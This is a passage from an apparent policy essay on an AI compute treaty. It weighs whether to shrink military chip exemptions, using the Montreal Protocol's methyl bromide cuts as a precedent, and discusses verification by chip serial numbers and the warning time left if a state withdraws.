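A government that sees its exemption ending may leave the treaty or move the work somewhere secret. This is a good objection to narrowing exemptions, because states do leave arms agreements, and bringing 50,000 exempt chips under monitoring would not be worth losing the United States or China from the treaty.

The schedule is somewhat less demanding than it seems. The progress that makes exempt chips more dangerous also lets their owner train an equally capable model on a third of the chips a year later. The owner also keeps the chips that leave the allowance, about 66,700 in the first year, and can use them for anything it is willing to have monitored. But a military would still lose something real, because some of its work, such as simulating weapons, gains nothing from better AI training, and because it will not be content with last year's capability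 while its rivals are improving.

No country left the Montreal Protocol over methyl bromide, although the cuts were expensive for growers. The United States started with an exemption of more than a third of its 1991 consumption and had over a decade to phase it out. By the end, most growers also had a substitute. The equivalent for a military would be a check that verifies its work without exposing it. Without such a check, a shrinking exemption would force the military to choose between revealing secrets and giving up chips, and it would be most likely to quit the regime at that point. Governments would do better to spend some of the money they would use arguing over the exemption's size on developing the check.

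Some people probably hid methyl bromide, or at least did not report it, as the estimate of 1,000 tons suggests. Argentina's last critical-use exemption was for 2022. It reported consumption equivalent to about 32 tons for 2025, when its limit was zero, and the Ozone Secretariat is waiting for an explanation. Both amounts are much less than the 16,050 tons that developed countries could use legally in 2005.

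Exempt chips should be harder to hide than an old gas cylinder if the inspectorate registers their serial numbers at the start. Every chip that leaves the allowance then has to appear at a monitored site or in a record of supervised destruction. In the first year, inspectors would expect to see those 66,700 chips, and they would easily notice a shortfall of 5,000 without entering the exempt building. A permanent exemption never provides this test. The test would not find chips that the country had failed to declare, but those are a danger whether or not the exemption shrinks.

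Withdrawal is harder to prevent, though a treaty can make it less attractive. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries outside the agreement could not expect to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could also impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack facilities being used to develop superintelligence. These threats would probably deter a small country more than either of the two countries that matter most.

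The stronger reply is that a shrinking allowance limits the damage if a country quits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. If a compute treaty did the same, a country with a fixed allowance of 100,000 chips could give notice in the third year and finish the run in the table within five days, while still legally a member. With the shrinking allowance, the run would take 116 days, which would give other governments some time to negotiate or prepare.

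Negotiators may still have to accept slower cuts to keep a major power in the agreement. If the allowance only halved each year, the country would have 12,500 exempt chips after three years instead of 3,700, and the warning time would fall from 116 days to 34.
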